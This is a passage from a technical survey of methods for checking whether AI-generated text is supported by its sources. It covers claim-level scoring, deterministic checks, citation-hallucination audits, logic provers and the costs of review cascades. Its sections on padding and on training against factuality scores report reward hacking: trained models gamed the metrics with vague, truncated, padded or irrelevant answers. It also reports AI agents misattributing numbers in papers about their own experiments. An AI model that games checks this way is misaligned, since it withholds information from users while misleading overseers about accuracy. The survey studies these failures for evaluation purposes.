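A generator can also satisfy a check without correcting anything. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which describes a set of factuality benchmarks, gives the example of a user asking for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer reads "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports that sentence, so an entailment check should pass it, but it doesn't give any of the reasons the user asked for.

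*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) calls a claim vague when it leaves so much unspecified that many different situations would fit it and nobody can reliably check it against the source. Milder vagueness is easy to check and usually passes, because a less specific claim is true in more circumstances. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) measured this trade-off on two sets of factual questions and found that models could be right more often by giving less specific answers. Being less specific is honest when the source is imprecise, but when the source gives an exact figure, it withholds that figure from the reader for no reason.

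Many checks score a text by the share of its claims that are supported. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, adding $k$ more supported claims changes the score from $F/T$ to

$$\frac{F+k}{T+k}$$

which is higher whenever the text has at least one unsupported claim. The new claims can be trivial or repeat what the text already states. Deleting every claim that is at all risky raises the score as well.

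If the extractor lists the causal link in the contractor text as a fourth claim, the check correctly rejects it. The table compares ways to raise the score in that case. Its last column shows how many of three facts from the source each version includes: the rise from 120 to 150, the new contractor and the loss of two support staff.

| Version | Supported / all claims | Score | Facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
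| Original | 3 / 4 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Original, plus "The company has a support team" and three similar claims | 7 / 8 | 0.88 | 2 |
| Original, with three supported claims repeated in other words | 6 / 7 | 0.86 | 2 |
| "The company changed its delivery contractor on 3 May." | 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| "Complaints rose at a time of change for the company." | 2 / 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The careful version given earlier | 5 / 5 | 1.00 | 3 |

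The second and third versions still blame the contractor. The fourth and fifth score as well as the careful version and are much easier for a generator to write.

Requiring every claim to pass removes the reward for padding but increases the reward for brevity, because each additional claim is another chance to fail, as it is when a claim is split. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, a text with five claims passes 77% of the time and one with twenty passes 36% of the time.

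Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that padding can raise a text's FActScore. They trained models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts. One Mistral model scored 54% on ordinary biographies, 83% when trained to state obvious facts, and 78% when trained to repeat facts. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, reached 82% with obvious facts.

Their remedy is to choose which claims count before checking any. A program drops claims that another claim already entails, and gives little or no weight to claims true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists". The Mistral scores then became 50% for ordinary biographies, 36% for obvious facts and 22% for repetition, while GPT-2's fell below 1%. The method relies on entailment models to compare claims, so it makes some of the same mistakes. It also can't detect when an important fact is missing.

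Detecting omissions requires some idea of what the text should contain. *The FACTS Leaderboard* uses two judges to decide whether each answer sufficiently addresses the user's request, and counts answers that don't as inaccurate even if every claim is supported. This removes the emptiest answers, though an answer that mentions the contractor but leaves out the staff loss might still count as sufficient. A list of required facts, like the three in the table, is stricter, but someone has to write it for each source.

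### Training against a factuality score

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program or judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of answers that score well. If the scoring wrongly rewards some kind of answer, the model can learn to produce it regularly. Several studies since 2025 have used factuality scores in this way, mostly checking claims against web pages instead of a supplied source.

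Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used supplied sources for part of their training. A model got the main reward only if a judge found every claim in its answer supported. On the FACTS Grounding benchmark, the supported share of one model's claims rose from 85.2% to 95.4%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2. Unsupported claims fell from about 2.1 per answer to 0.3, and supported ones from about 12.1 to 5.9. The model had learned to avoid errors partly by writing brief or uninformative answers, even though the reward penalized giving little information.

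They tried two other countermeasures. Rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's didn't noticeably increase the number of claims. Directly rewarding the number of claims increased it, but gave the lowest accuracy on all three benchmarks they used.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found a different kind of evasion. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to score well on VeriScore, which extracts claims and checks them against search results. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

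| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Supported share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with ten times the weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

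The detail reward grows with the number of supported claims. It improved both factuality measures but made the answers worse, because the model added general facts that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model said he was an immigration attorney, offered to explain immigration law and then listed many correct facts about it. The relevance reward, which a model received when a judge preferred its answer to the original model's, largely fixed this, but the problem returned when detail was weighted heavily.

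Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, also found that training against VeriScore produced irrelevant or trivially true statements. They replaced the share of supported claims with an all-or-nothing reward, which an answer earns if a judge finds no contradiction between it and retrieved documents. Padding an answer therefore cannot make up for a detected error. The model could still earn the reward with very short answers until they strengthened a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. The reward is also more lenient than an entailment check, because it does not penalise invented claims that no retrieved document contradicts.

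Rewarding coverage alone leads to the opposite problem. In *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models rewarded for covering the points on a list of criteria gave more complete answers, but the answers were also longer and contained more unnecessary or false content. On one set of medical questions, the trained model won only 10.6% of comparisons with the original model. A reward that also required each part of an answer to be necessary and correct raised the win rate to 68.0%, with similar coverage and shorter answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly combines a prepared checklist of facts with rewards for general quality and a penalty for excessive length.

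Training of this kind has also removed many errors without removing useful content. With the relevance reward, the Llama model made half as many unsupported claims as before and about a quarter more supported ones. The all-or-nothing reward reduced the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, and nearly all of the drop was in wrong claims, since correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

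*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) took its reward from classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and multiplied it by scores for legibility and substance. The system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model writing fewer hallucinations. The rest came from detecting and correcting them while the model was writing.

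The reliability of such figures depends on how the final text was scored. Wang and colleagues used the same judge for training and for their FACTS Grounding results, so if the model had learned to make errors that the judge misses, those errors would count as improvements. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained and tested with different versions of VeriScore and had no human ratings. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with a Qwen judge and tested with GPT-4.1 models, so their model is less likely to have learned only to exploit one judge's blind spots. But the research on shared errors suggests that a different judge may still miss some of the same claims.

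## What deterministic checks can settle

A deterministic check is a fixed program with no model in it, so it always gives the same verdict on the same input. It can answer narrow questions, such as whether a number appears in the source, but it can't decide in general whether the source supports a claim. If a claim passes the number check, that proves only that the number appears in the source.

The table shows six common checks applied to the contractor text: "The company changed its delivery contractor on 3 May. Therefore complaints rose by 25%, from 120 to 150."

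| Check | What the program compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | Quoted words with the source | The first sentence would pass as a quotation |
| Existence of a cited work | A citation with a catalogue | Nothing to check |
| Permitted names | Names in the text with a list from the source | Pass |
| Numbers in the source | Numbers in the text with those in the source | 3, 120 and 150 pass, 25 fails |
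| Recalculation | A figure with the result of a formula | 25% passes |
| Required evidence type | The type of claim with the type of record it cites | Depends on how the generator labels the claim |

The first five checks would give the same results if the text had "meanwhile" in place of "therefore".

### Exact quotation

A string-matching check passes a quotation if the source contains the same string of characters. Developers usually remove differences in line breaks and quotation marks first, because these would cause false alarms.

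A pass proves that the words are in the source, but they may mean something else there. If a source contained the sentence "There is no evidence that the new contractor caused the rise", the program would find "the new contractor caused the rise" in it word for word. Requiring whole sentences would prevent this.

The check also misses anything outside quotation marks. *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), an order by a Delaware judge, describes a brief that lawyers had revised with generative AI. After the other side pointed out invented quotations, the lawyers filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate statements of law. A quotation check would have flagged those statements in the first brief but not in the corrected one.

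Some systems prevent misquotation by having a program copy the quoted words. The developer Simon Willison describes an early version, which Matt Yeung called Deterministic Quoting. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a similar feature of the Claude models, explains that a program splits each document into sentences, and the model refers to them in a fixed format as it writes. A program then converts each reference into the sentence's text and location. If the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", a claim about the grass comes with the first sentence and its character positions, 0 to 20. Anthropic has described these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents".

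The guarantee means that the cited passage exists, but the model still selects which passage to cite. It could attach the sentence about the new contractor to a claim that the contractor caused the rise, or it may leave a claim without a citation. The feature doesn't guarantee that a field has a value or a citation, so Anthropic advises developers who extract data this way to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, which a short program can do.

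### Permitted names and numbers

A name check passes a text if every name in it is on a list taken from the source, and a number check does the same with numbers. If $N(t)$ is the set of names or numbers in the text and $N(S)$ the set in the source, the rule is

$$N(t) \subseteq N(S)$$

Exact matching rejects the correct figure of 25% because it does not appear in the source. It can also reject a number because of its format. The source has "two of its ten staff", so "2 of its 10 staff" fails unless the program converts words to digits.

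A pass proves only that the names and numbers occur somewhere in the source, not that the sentence matches them correctly. If the source reports that complaints rose from 120 in April to 150 in May, the sentence "Complaints fell from 150 in April to 120 in May" still passes both checks. This error is misattribution, where a real value is attached to the wrong thing. If the source is a table, a stricter program can look up the complaints for May and require 150, but only after the sentence has been matched to the right cell.

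Accidental matches also become more likely as the source gets longer. If a report contains 40 of the whole numbers from 1 to 99, a percentage picked at random from that range has about a 40% chance of matching one.

### Recalculated figures

To accept the 25%, a program needs a formula and the right inputs. The contractor text makes this easy because "rose by 25%, from 120 to 150" fits a pattern that a program can recognise without a model: "rose by $X$%, from $A$ to $B$". The figure passes if it matches the calculation after rounding. When $X$ has $d$ decimal places, the rule is

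$$\left|\,X - 100\cdot\frac{B-A}{A}\,\right| \le \frac{1}{2}\cdot 10^{-d}$$

If complaints had risen from 120 to 151, the exact increase would be 25.83%. "26%" and "25.8%" would pass, and "25%" would fail.

If the arithmetic check passes, the percentage follows from the two counts. A separate check has to confirm that the counts appear in the source, and neither check confirms that the counts are of complaints.

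The program is much less reliable when it isn't given the formula. Suppose it accepts any percentage it can get by dividing one number in the source by another. The false claim "Complaints rose by 20%" then passes, because two of ten staff is 20%. The claim would also pass if the program accepted the increase divided by the later count, since 30 / 150 is 20%.

### Required evidence types

Some checks sort claims and source records into types, and require each type of claim to cite a certain type of record. For example, a company could require every causal claim to cite a sentence that someone has labelled as stating a cause. The contractor source has no such sentence, so a claim labelled "cause" would fail no matter which sentence it cited.

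This rule can catch the unsupported "therefore" only if the generator labels its sentence as causal rather than as a sequence of events. A pass also shows only that the cited record is of the right type, so a sentence about what caused last year's complaints would satisfy the rule even if it didn't support the claim.

### VerityGate

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested a system that combines four of these rules to check explanations of credit card recommendations. An optimisation program first chooses one to three cards to suit a person's spending and outputs its reasons as records, each with an identifier and a type. One type gives the best card for a category such as dining, and another gives the spending at which a card's annual fee pays for itself.

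A language model then writes the explanation as a list of claims. For each claim, it also fills in fields that declare the claim's type, the records it rests on, and the names and numbers it uses. VerityGate applies four rules to these fields:

1. Every cited record must exist.
2. Every declared name must be on the permitted list.
3. Every declared number must exactly match a permitted string. The numbers 0 to 3 are always permitted.
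4. The claim must cite the type of record that its own type requires. For example, a comparison must cite a record of the best card in a category.

VerityGate drops any claim that breaks a rule and shows the user the rest. It can first send the errors back to the model for one round of repair.

Gupta used 50 spending profiles, three goals and three models. For each profile and goal, each model wrote one explanation with the full records and one with only a short summary of the recommendation. This gave 900 explanations without repair and another 900 with it. The table shows the results with the full records.

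| Model | Claims that passed, before repair | After repair | Passing claims per explanation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |

Repair clearly raised GPT-4o-mini's pass rate. Llama's gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and Sonnet's was slight. Users would have seen fewer claims from Llama and Sonnet after repair, so part of the improvement may have come from leaving claims out. VerityGate favors such omissions because it keeps whichever version has fewer failing claims. A second round of repair did not clearly help Sonnet.

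Almost all the claims that still failed after repair broke the rule about evidence types: 97.0% of GPT-4o-mini's, 98.7% of Llama's and all 841 of Sonnet's. Sonnet almost never broke the other rules. Across its 150 explanations, it declared one number that wasn't permitted and no wrong names or records.

When a claim broke the evidence-type rule, the model had usually cited a record, but of the wrong type. This was true of 138 of the 139 such claims in a smaller rerun. The first prompt gave the type of every record but didn't explain which type each claim needed, so the models were breaking a rule they hadn't been given. Hundreds of claims still failed after the repair message stated the rule.

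Gupta asked three people whether the cited records reasonably supported 25 of these rejected claims. A majority agreed with the rejection in 22 cases. One rater was more lenient and accepted records of the final totals as support for comparisons, which Gupta considers a defensible standard.

VerityGate can reject true sentences, so these rejection rates do not measure how much of the prose is false. It rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims before repair, but a true sentence fails if the model cites the wrong type of record or declares 2400.0 where the permitted string is 2400.00. In another sample of 25 claims, VerityGate had rejected four that all three raters accepted, mainly because of such differences in format. Converting both strings to numbers before comparing them would remove this kind of false alarm.

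The opposite error, passing an unsupported claim, is harder to fix. VerityGate checks only the fields the model declares, not the prose. One claim mentioned "general purchases", which wasn't on the permitted list, but the model had left the fields for names and numbers empty, so the claim passed. All three raters rejected it. Similarly, a model could write that complaints rose by 40%, declare only 120 and 150, and pass the number rule.

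A second program could search the prose for digits and compare them with the declared numbers. Names are harder to find this way because writers shorten and paraphrase them.

### Whether a cited work exists

When a text cites a court case or a paper, a program can search a catalogue for it. A match proves that a work with those details exists.

Deterministic checks would catch the best-known errors in court filings. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has identified 2,334 cases involving AI-invented material. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers only cases in which a court dealt with the problem,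 so it omits fake citations that nobody noticed.

Hallucinated citations in research papers increased quickly through 2025. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They estimate that four large archives gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. The rate in August ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, an archive of biology papers, to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Among bioRxiv papers that journals later published, 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still in the published version.

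An audit in *The Lancet* found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to a summary in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). The audit doesn't prove that language models invented all of these references, since some may come from deliberate fraud.

A failed search doesn't prove that a work is invented. The first search by Zhao, Wang and colleagues found no match for 4.9% of references. Many of these were news articles or other non-academic sources, or had titles that the program had extracted incorrectly. The researchers used a language model to filter and clean the unmatched references, then searched Google Scholar for those that remained. Even then, they didn't call any individual reference fake. They took the share of unmatched references before language models became common as the normal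 error rate and counted only the increase:

$$\text{hallucinated share} \approx \text{unmatched share now} - \text{unmatched share before}$$

This is a simplified form of the earlier correction for a check's error rate. It treats the old unmatched share as the rate of false alarms and assumes the search catches every invented reference. The search looked only at titles, so it would miss a real title with invented authors, and the true number of invented references is probably higher.

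People who check suspicious references by hand also find many false alarms or cases they can't settle. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, confirmed only 30 of 464 candidates as hallucinated, using a deliberately cautious standard.

Badalova and Mayr tested five reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified 71 by hand and found problems with the other 33, including real works with wrong details.

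| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

HalRef flagged about the same share of good references as of bad ones, so it did no better than chance. It is designed for papers in one conference's format, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document.

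False alarms matter more in ordinary papers, where hallucinated references are rare. On arXiv, an archive of science papers, about four references in 1,000 were hallucinated by August 2025. A tool that flags half of all good references, as RefChecker did here, would raise about 500 false alarms for every four hallucinated references.

Some of these tools aren't fully deterministic either. RefChecker, for example, uses a language model to investigate suspicious references. Even a simple lookup can return a different result after someone updates the catalogue, unless the tool's builder keeps a fixed copy.

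A checker can also pass a document because it failed to extract the references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) rechecked 50 survey papers about AI and found 13 fabricated references in four of them. An earlier version of the audit had extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, including three of those four. A checker should therefore report how many references it tested as well as how many it flagged.

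### Whether the cited work supports the claim

Once a program has found the cited work, someone still has to read it. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a lookup tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database. Hicks recommends using the tool to find fake cases and reading carefully to find real cases that don't support the point. A third error is relying on a decision that a later court has overturned. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a database that tracks how later courts have treated each case.

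The corrected brief in the Delaware case cited a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, so a lookup would have passed the citation. But the brief cited it for a general statement about the financial interests of people who manage companies. The judge found that this idea was absent from *Perconti*, which concerned the use of company money for personal benefit.

Real cases cited for the wrong point take much more work to count than fake cases. The closest figure comes from a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. That range doesn't separate miscited cases from other errors, but it shows that access to real documents doesn't eliminate hallucinations. The decline in Charlotin's figures may reflect fewer invented cases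 without any improvement in how lawyers' AI tools describe real ones.

### Logic provers

A theorem prover is a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from premises by the rules of formal logic. This seems closer to testing whether a source supports a claim than matching names or numbers does.

Pei, Du and Jin (2025), in *FoVer*, use a prover called Z3 to check reasoning written in ordinary language. Premises $P$ entail a conclusion $q$ exactly when it's impossible for all the premises to be true and $q$ false:

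$$P \models q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P \cup \{\neg q\} \text{ is unsatisfiable}$$

FoVer first checks that the premises $P$ are consistent, because contradictory premises entail everything. Z3 then tests whether $P$ and the negation of $q$ can be true together. If they can't, $q$ follows from $P$. FoVer also tests $P$ together with $q$, and if that combination is impossible, the premises contradict $q$. If both combinations are possible, the answer is undetermined.

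Z3 gives reliable answers about formulas, but it can't process English. A language model first has to translate the text into code that states the premises and the conclusion, so what Z3 proves depends on that translation.

A model might translate "therefore" in the contractor text as $p \rightarrow q$ ("if $p$ then $q$"), where $p$ is the change of contractor and $q$ is the rise in complaints. In formal logic, this formula is true whenever $q$ is true. Because the source establishes $q$, Z3 would prove the formula for any $p$, the same flaw as in the earlier test that added $p$ to the source. A better translation uses a separate relation, such as $\text{Caused}(p, q)$. The source doesn't establish that relation, so Z3 would correctly return "undetermined".

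The model can also supply missing premises. FoVer lets it add "common knowledge", unstated assumptions that it identifies as necessary for the conclusion. The program raises an error if the model adds the conclusion itself. But the model could add the premise that whenever complaints rise after a change of contractor, the change caused the rise. Z3 would then correctly prove the causal link from a premise that the source doesn't contain. Someone would have to check whether the source supports that premise.

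Pei and colleagues tested FoVer with and without these added assumptions. ProofWriter consists of artificial puzzles with explicit facts and rules, and the other two datasets contain reasoning that language models wrote when answering questions. The table gives accuracy with GPT-4o.

| Test | GPT-4o alone | FoVer, no added assumptions | FoVer, with added assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 43.5% | 95.5% | 89.5% |
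| MuSiQue answers | 55.0% | 70.0% | 74.2% |
| StrategyQA answers | 79.2% | 50.8% | 59.2% |

FoVer did very well on ProofWriter, where the text needs little interpretation. Adding assumptions made FoVer perform worse there, because the puzzles' rules often contradict the real world and so conflicted with the model's knowledge. A source with an unusual but valid rule could cause the same conflict.

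StrategyQA questions are more abstract and ambiguous, and FoVer did worse on them than GPT-4o alone. Ordinary reasoning leaves many steps unstated, and a prover often can't complete it unless those steps are added as assumptions. With added assumptions, 28% of the translations failed to run, and Pei and colleagues counted these as wrong. Of those that ran, 83% gave the right verdict, compared with 68% without added assumptions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably write code that runs more often, but code that runs can still misrepresent the sentence.

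Amazon sells a service based on the same idea. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes how the service uses formal logic to compare a model's answers with a policy, a set of rules that a company defines. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the service extracts these rules from a document such as a staff handbook and translates them into logic. AWS says several language models then translate the text under review into logic as well.

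An error in either translation can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose a handbook allows parental leave after 12 months of service, except for temporary staff. If the translated policy omits the exception, the prover will always accept the claim that a temporary employee with 12 months of service qualifies for leave. Using several models to translate the answer may catch some mistakes, but models often make the same errors.

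AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) reports "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". That figure is a best case, and it doesn't show how many incorrect responses the service catches.

AWS recommends that developers test the translation with sample questions and answers before using a policy. They can then save a fixed version of the policy, so a person can review the company's rules once and reuse them. But the service translates each new answer as it arrives, and nobody reviews that translation before the prover uses it.

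## Cost, coverage and the order of checks

A deterministic number check is cheap but misses misattribution. A judge may detect misattribution, but every verdict costs money and some are wrong. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, ran both kinds of check on the same claims, so their results show how much each adds to the other.

### Tracing numbers to the right experiment

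The claims come from papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments for a public benchmark, and the source is the agents' result files. Annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. They found that 158 of the other 211 were traceable, meaning that a result file contained that value for the quantity the paper described.

The remaining 53 were unsupported, but 47 of them appeared in the agent's files for a different experiment, metric or run. After weighting the sample to represent all the claims in the papers, the researchers estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way. One paper gave an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. A program that checked only whether each value appeared in the files accepted 87% of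 the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in another.

Their own deterministic checker also compares words. For each value in the files that matches the number, it takes the words in the value's label, line and file path ($E$) and the words around the number in the paper ($C$). The context score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

Suppose a sentence has ten content words, a file entry has five, and they share four. Together they contain 11 different words, so the score is 4 / √(11 × 10), or 0.38. If they shared only one word, the score would be 0.08, below the checker's threshold of 0.12.

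In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched a file entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and scored 0.38. In another, the reported result of 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number. The annotators agreed with both verdicts.

A large file may hold hundreds of similar results under similar labels, and a wrong number could match one of them by chance. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values close to the number being checked. For 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the number only if it scores higher than every decoy.

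The context score raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoy test left that share unchanged but cut the share of deliberately false values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. It also cut the share of traceable numbers certified from 60% to 49%. A user concerned only with misattribution could omit the decoy test.

### The checker and the judge compared

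The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, received the annotators' guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching file entries from the checker's search. The table covers the 129 claims not used for tuning, 94 of which are traceable. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are traceable. Recall, which earlier sections call specificity, is the share of traceable claims that the method accepts.

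| Method | Accepted | Traceable among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 127 | 94 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Deterministic checker | 57 | 51 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Judge | 102 | 91 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Both checker and judge | 52 | 51 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

Across all 211 claims, the judge accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, and all 19 were misattributed. The checker accepted 7. Much of this difference is because the checker accepts only about half as many claims as the judge. About 8% of the numbers the checker accepted were unsupported, compared with about 11% for the judge.

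The checker left 126 of the 211 claims uncertified, and 80 of those were traceable, so a builder who reported every uncertified number as false would be wrong more often than right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked at 37 of these misses. In 13, the checker found the right entry but scored it just below the threshold, usually because the descriptions of several numbers in the same sentence diluted the match. In six, the decoys matched equally well, and in the other 18 a different entry scored higher.

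A number that appears in no file may still be genuine, since the agent could have calculated it while writing and not saved it. The checker so needs a third outcome, "not settled", besides pass and fail. VerityGate lacks this outcome, which is one reason it removes true sentences.

### What the checks cost

A judge usually needs one model call per claim, and a panel of three judges needs three. HallDetect uses a smaller entailment model but may run it 31 times. Deterministic checks need no model calls.

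At September 2026 prices, Do Rosario and Atef paid $8.93 per 1,000 claims for GPT-6 Astra and about five cents for Jev. Requests to GPT-6 Astra averaged 843 tokens, or roughly 600 words, including the source. A longer source would raise the price roughly in proportion.

Rao and Callison-Burch also measured time. Their 5,003 judgements were not entailment checks, so the figures are only a guide.

| Model | Total cost | Cost per 1,000 judgements | Total time |
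|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.06 | $0.01 | 29 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $0.37 | 14 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $0.84 | 105 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $4.11 | 16 minutes |

The three language models handled at least as many requests at once as Jev did, so Jev's speed advantage would be larger under equal conditions.

Human time costs far more than any of these models, so a cheap model that raises many false alarms is expensive to use. In the earlier document with 100 claims, the check raised 19 false alarms. Assuming an editor needs three minutes for each and earns $30 an hour, reviewing them would cost $28.50, while GPT-6 Astra would check the whole document for 89 cents. Raising specificity by one percentage point would save about $1.40 of the editor's time, more than the model's entire bill.

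In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested how well models spot hallucinated references. The smallest open models flagged more than 95% of the references, so an editor would have had to check almost all of them by hand.

Models also sometimes change their verdict on the same item. When Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5.6 Luna the same 82 items twice, it repeated its verdict on 71. On one of their datasets, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once in five runs. Hosted models can also drift over months. On the main *HALLMARK* test, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of good references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September.

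A program always gives the same verdict on the same input, but someone has to maintain it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker failed to process 33 of 135 submissions, mostly because the result files were too large or took too long to search. The checker reads only LaTeX papers and machine-readable result files. An early version also searched a copy of the agent's own paper, so a number in the paper could match itself. Kim and colleagues found a bug in a program that converted references for one of their tests. It dropped the last author from some references, so the checker flagged good ones as incomplete. A judge handles new formats more easily, but its builder still needs fresh labelled samples.

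### Which check goes first

Suppose every claim goes through a deterministic check, a share $j$ goes to a judge and a share $h$ goes to a person. The average cost per claim is

$$c_{\text{program}} + j\,c_{\text{judge}} + h\,c_{\text{person}}$$

Sending a claim to the judge, GPT-6 Astra, costs $0.009. Sending it to an editor takes three minutes of their time and costs $1.50, about 170 times as much. Running the program first to avoid judge calls saves very little and can let errors through.

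Among the 129 claims, the judge rejected five of the 57 numbers that the checker had certified, and all five were unsupported. It accepted 50 of the 72 that the checker had not certified, and ten of those 50 were unsupported. The table uses these counts to compare three arrangements, assuming that the person makes no mistakes.

| Judge reads | Person reads | Judge calls | Claims for the person | Unsupported numbers that pass (of 35) | Cost per claim |
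|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker did not certify | What the judge rejects | 72 | 22 | 16 | $0.26 |
| Everything | What the judge rejects | 129 | 27 | 11 | $0.32 |
| What the checker certified | Everything that the two did not both accept | 57 | 77 | 1 | $0.90 |

The first arrangement passes more unsupported numbers than the judge alone would, because it adds the checker's mistakes to the judge's. It avoids 57 judge calls, which saves about 50 cents in total, but passes five errors that the judge would have caught. The third arrangement passes only one error but requires a person to read 60% of the claims. That share would be higher for complete papers, because the annotators' sample deliberately included extra certified claims.

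A compromise is to run the judge on everything and use the checker to choose which of the judge's passes to review. Of the numbers that both accepted, 2% were unsupported, compared with 20% of those that only the judge accepted. An editor with limited time should start with the judge's rejections and then read the numbers that only the judge accepted.

A claim that passes a deterministic check should skip the judge only if the check covers everything the claim says. If a sentence claims only that a document contains certain words, finding them is enough. Recalculating a percentage confirms only the arithmetic, so the claim still goes to the judge. A program can also send a misquotation or a wrong sum straight back to the generator, but a number it couldn't trace should go to the judge.

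For the contractor text, the programs would confirm the figures 120, 150 and 25%, and flag "Therefore". The judge would then receive the full source, the individual claims and the link written out as "The change of contractor led to the rise in complaints." A person would read anything on which a program and the judge disagree, and every link that could affect an important decision. The contractor link could affect such a decision, so a person should read it even if the judge accepts it.

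### Evidence from cascades

*HALLMARK* offers the best support for running a program before a language model. Kim and colleagues wrote a tool that compares references with bibliographic databases and labels each one as verified, hallucinated or uncertain. Only the uncertain ones go to a language model, which can make up to five tool calls. With GPT-5.1 as the model, this cascade caught 97.4% of the bad references and flagged 3.9% of the good ones.

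When GPT-5.1 ran first and could use the same tool whenever it chose, it caught 98.0% of the bad references but also flagged 47.0% of the good ones. Models with database access tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match, treating "not verified" as "false". In a set of 1,000 references with 20 bad ones, the cascade would raise about 38 false alarms, while running GPT-5.1 first would raise about 460.

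These results probably overstate how well the cascade works, because the researchers developed the tool and the benchmark together. The problem the cascade prevents also doesn't always occur. GPT-5.1 with free use of the tool flagged only 4.5% of the good references in a set of 341 that ChatGPT had written for literature reviews.

Two-model cascades have a weaker record. Do Rosario and Atef simulated one in which Jev answered first and passed the 30% of claims it was least confident about to GPT-6 Astra. The cost fell from $8.93 to $2.92 per 1,000 claims, and balanced accuracy was about the same (74.1 against 73.8). But the cascade accepted 19% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra alone.

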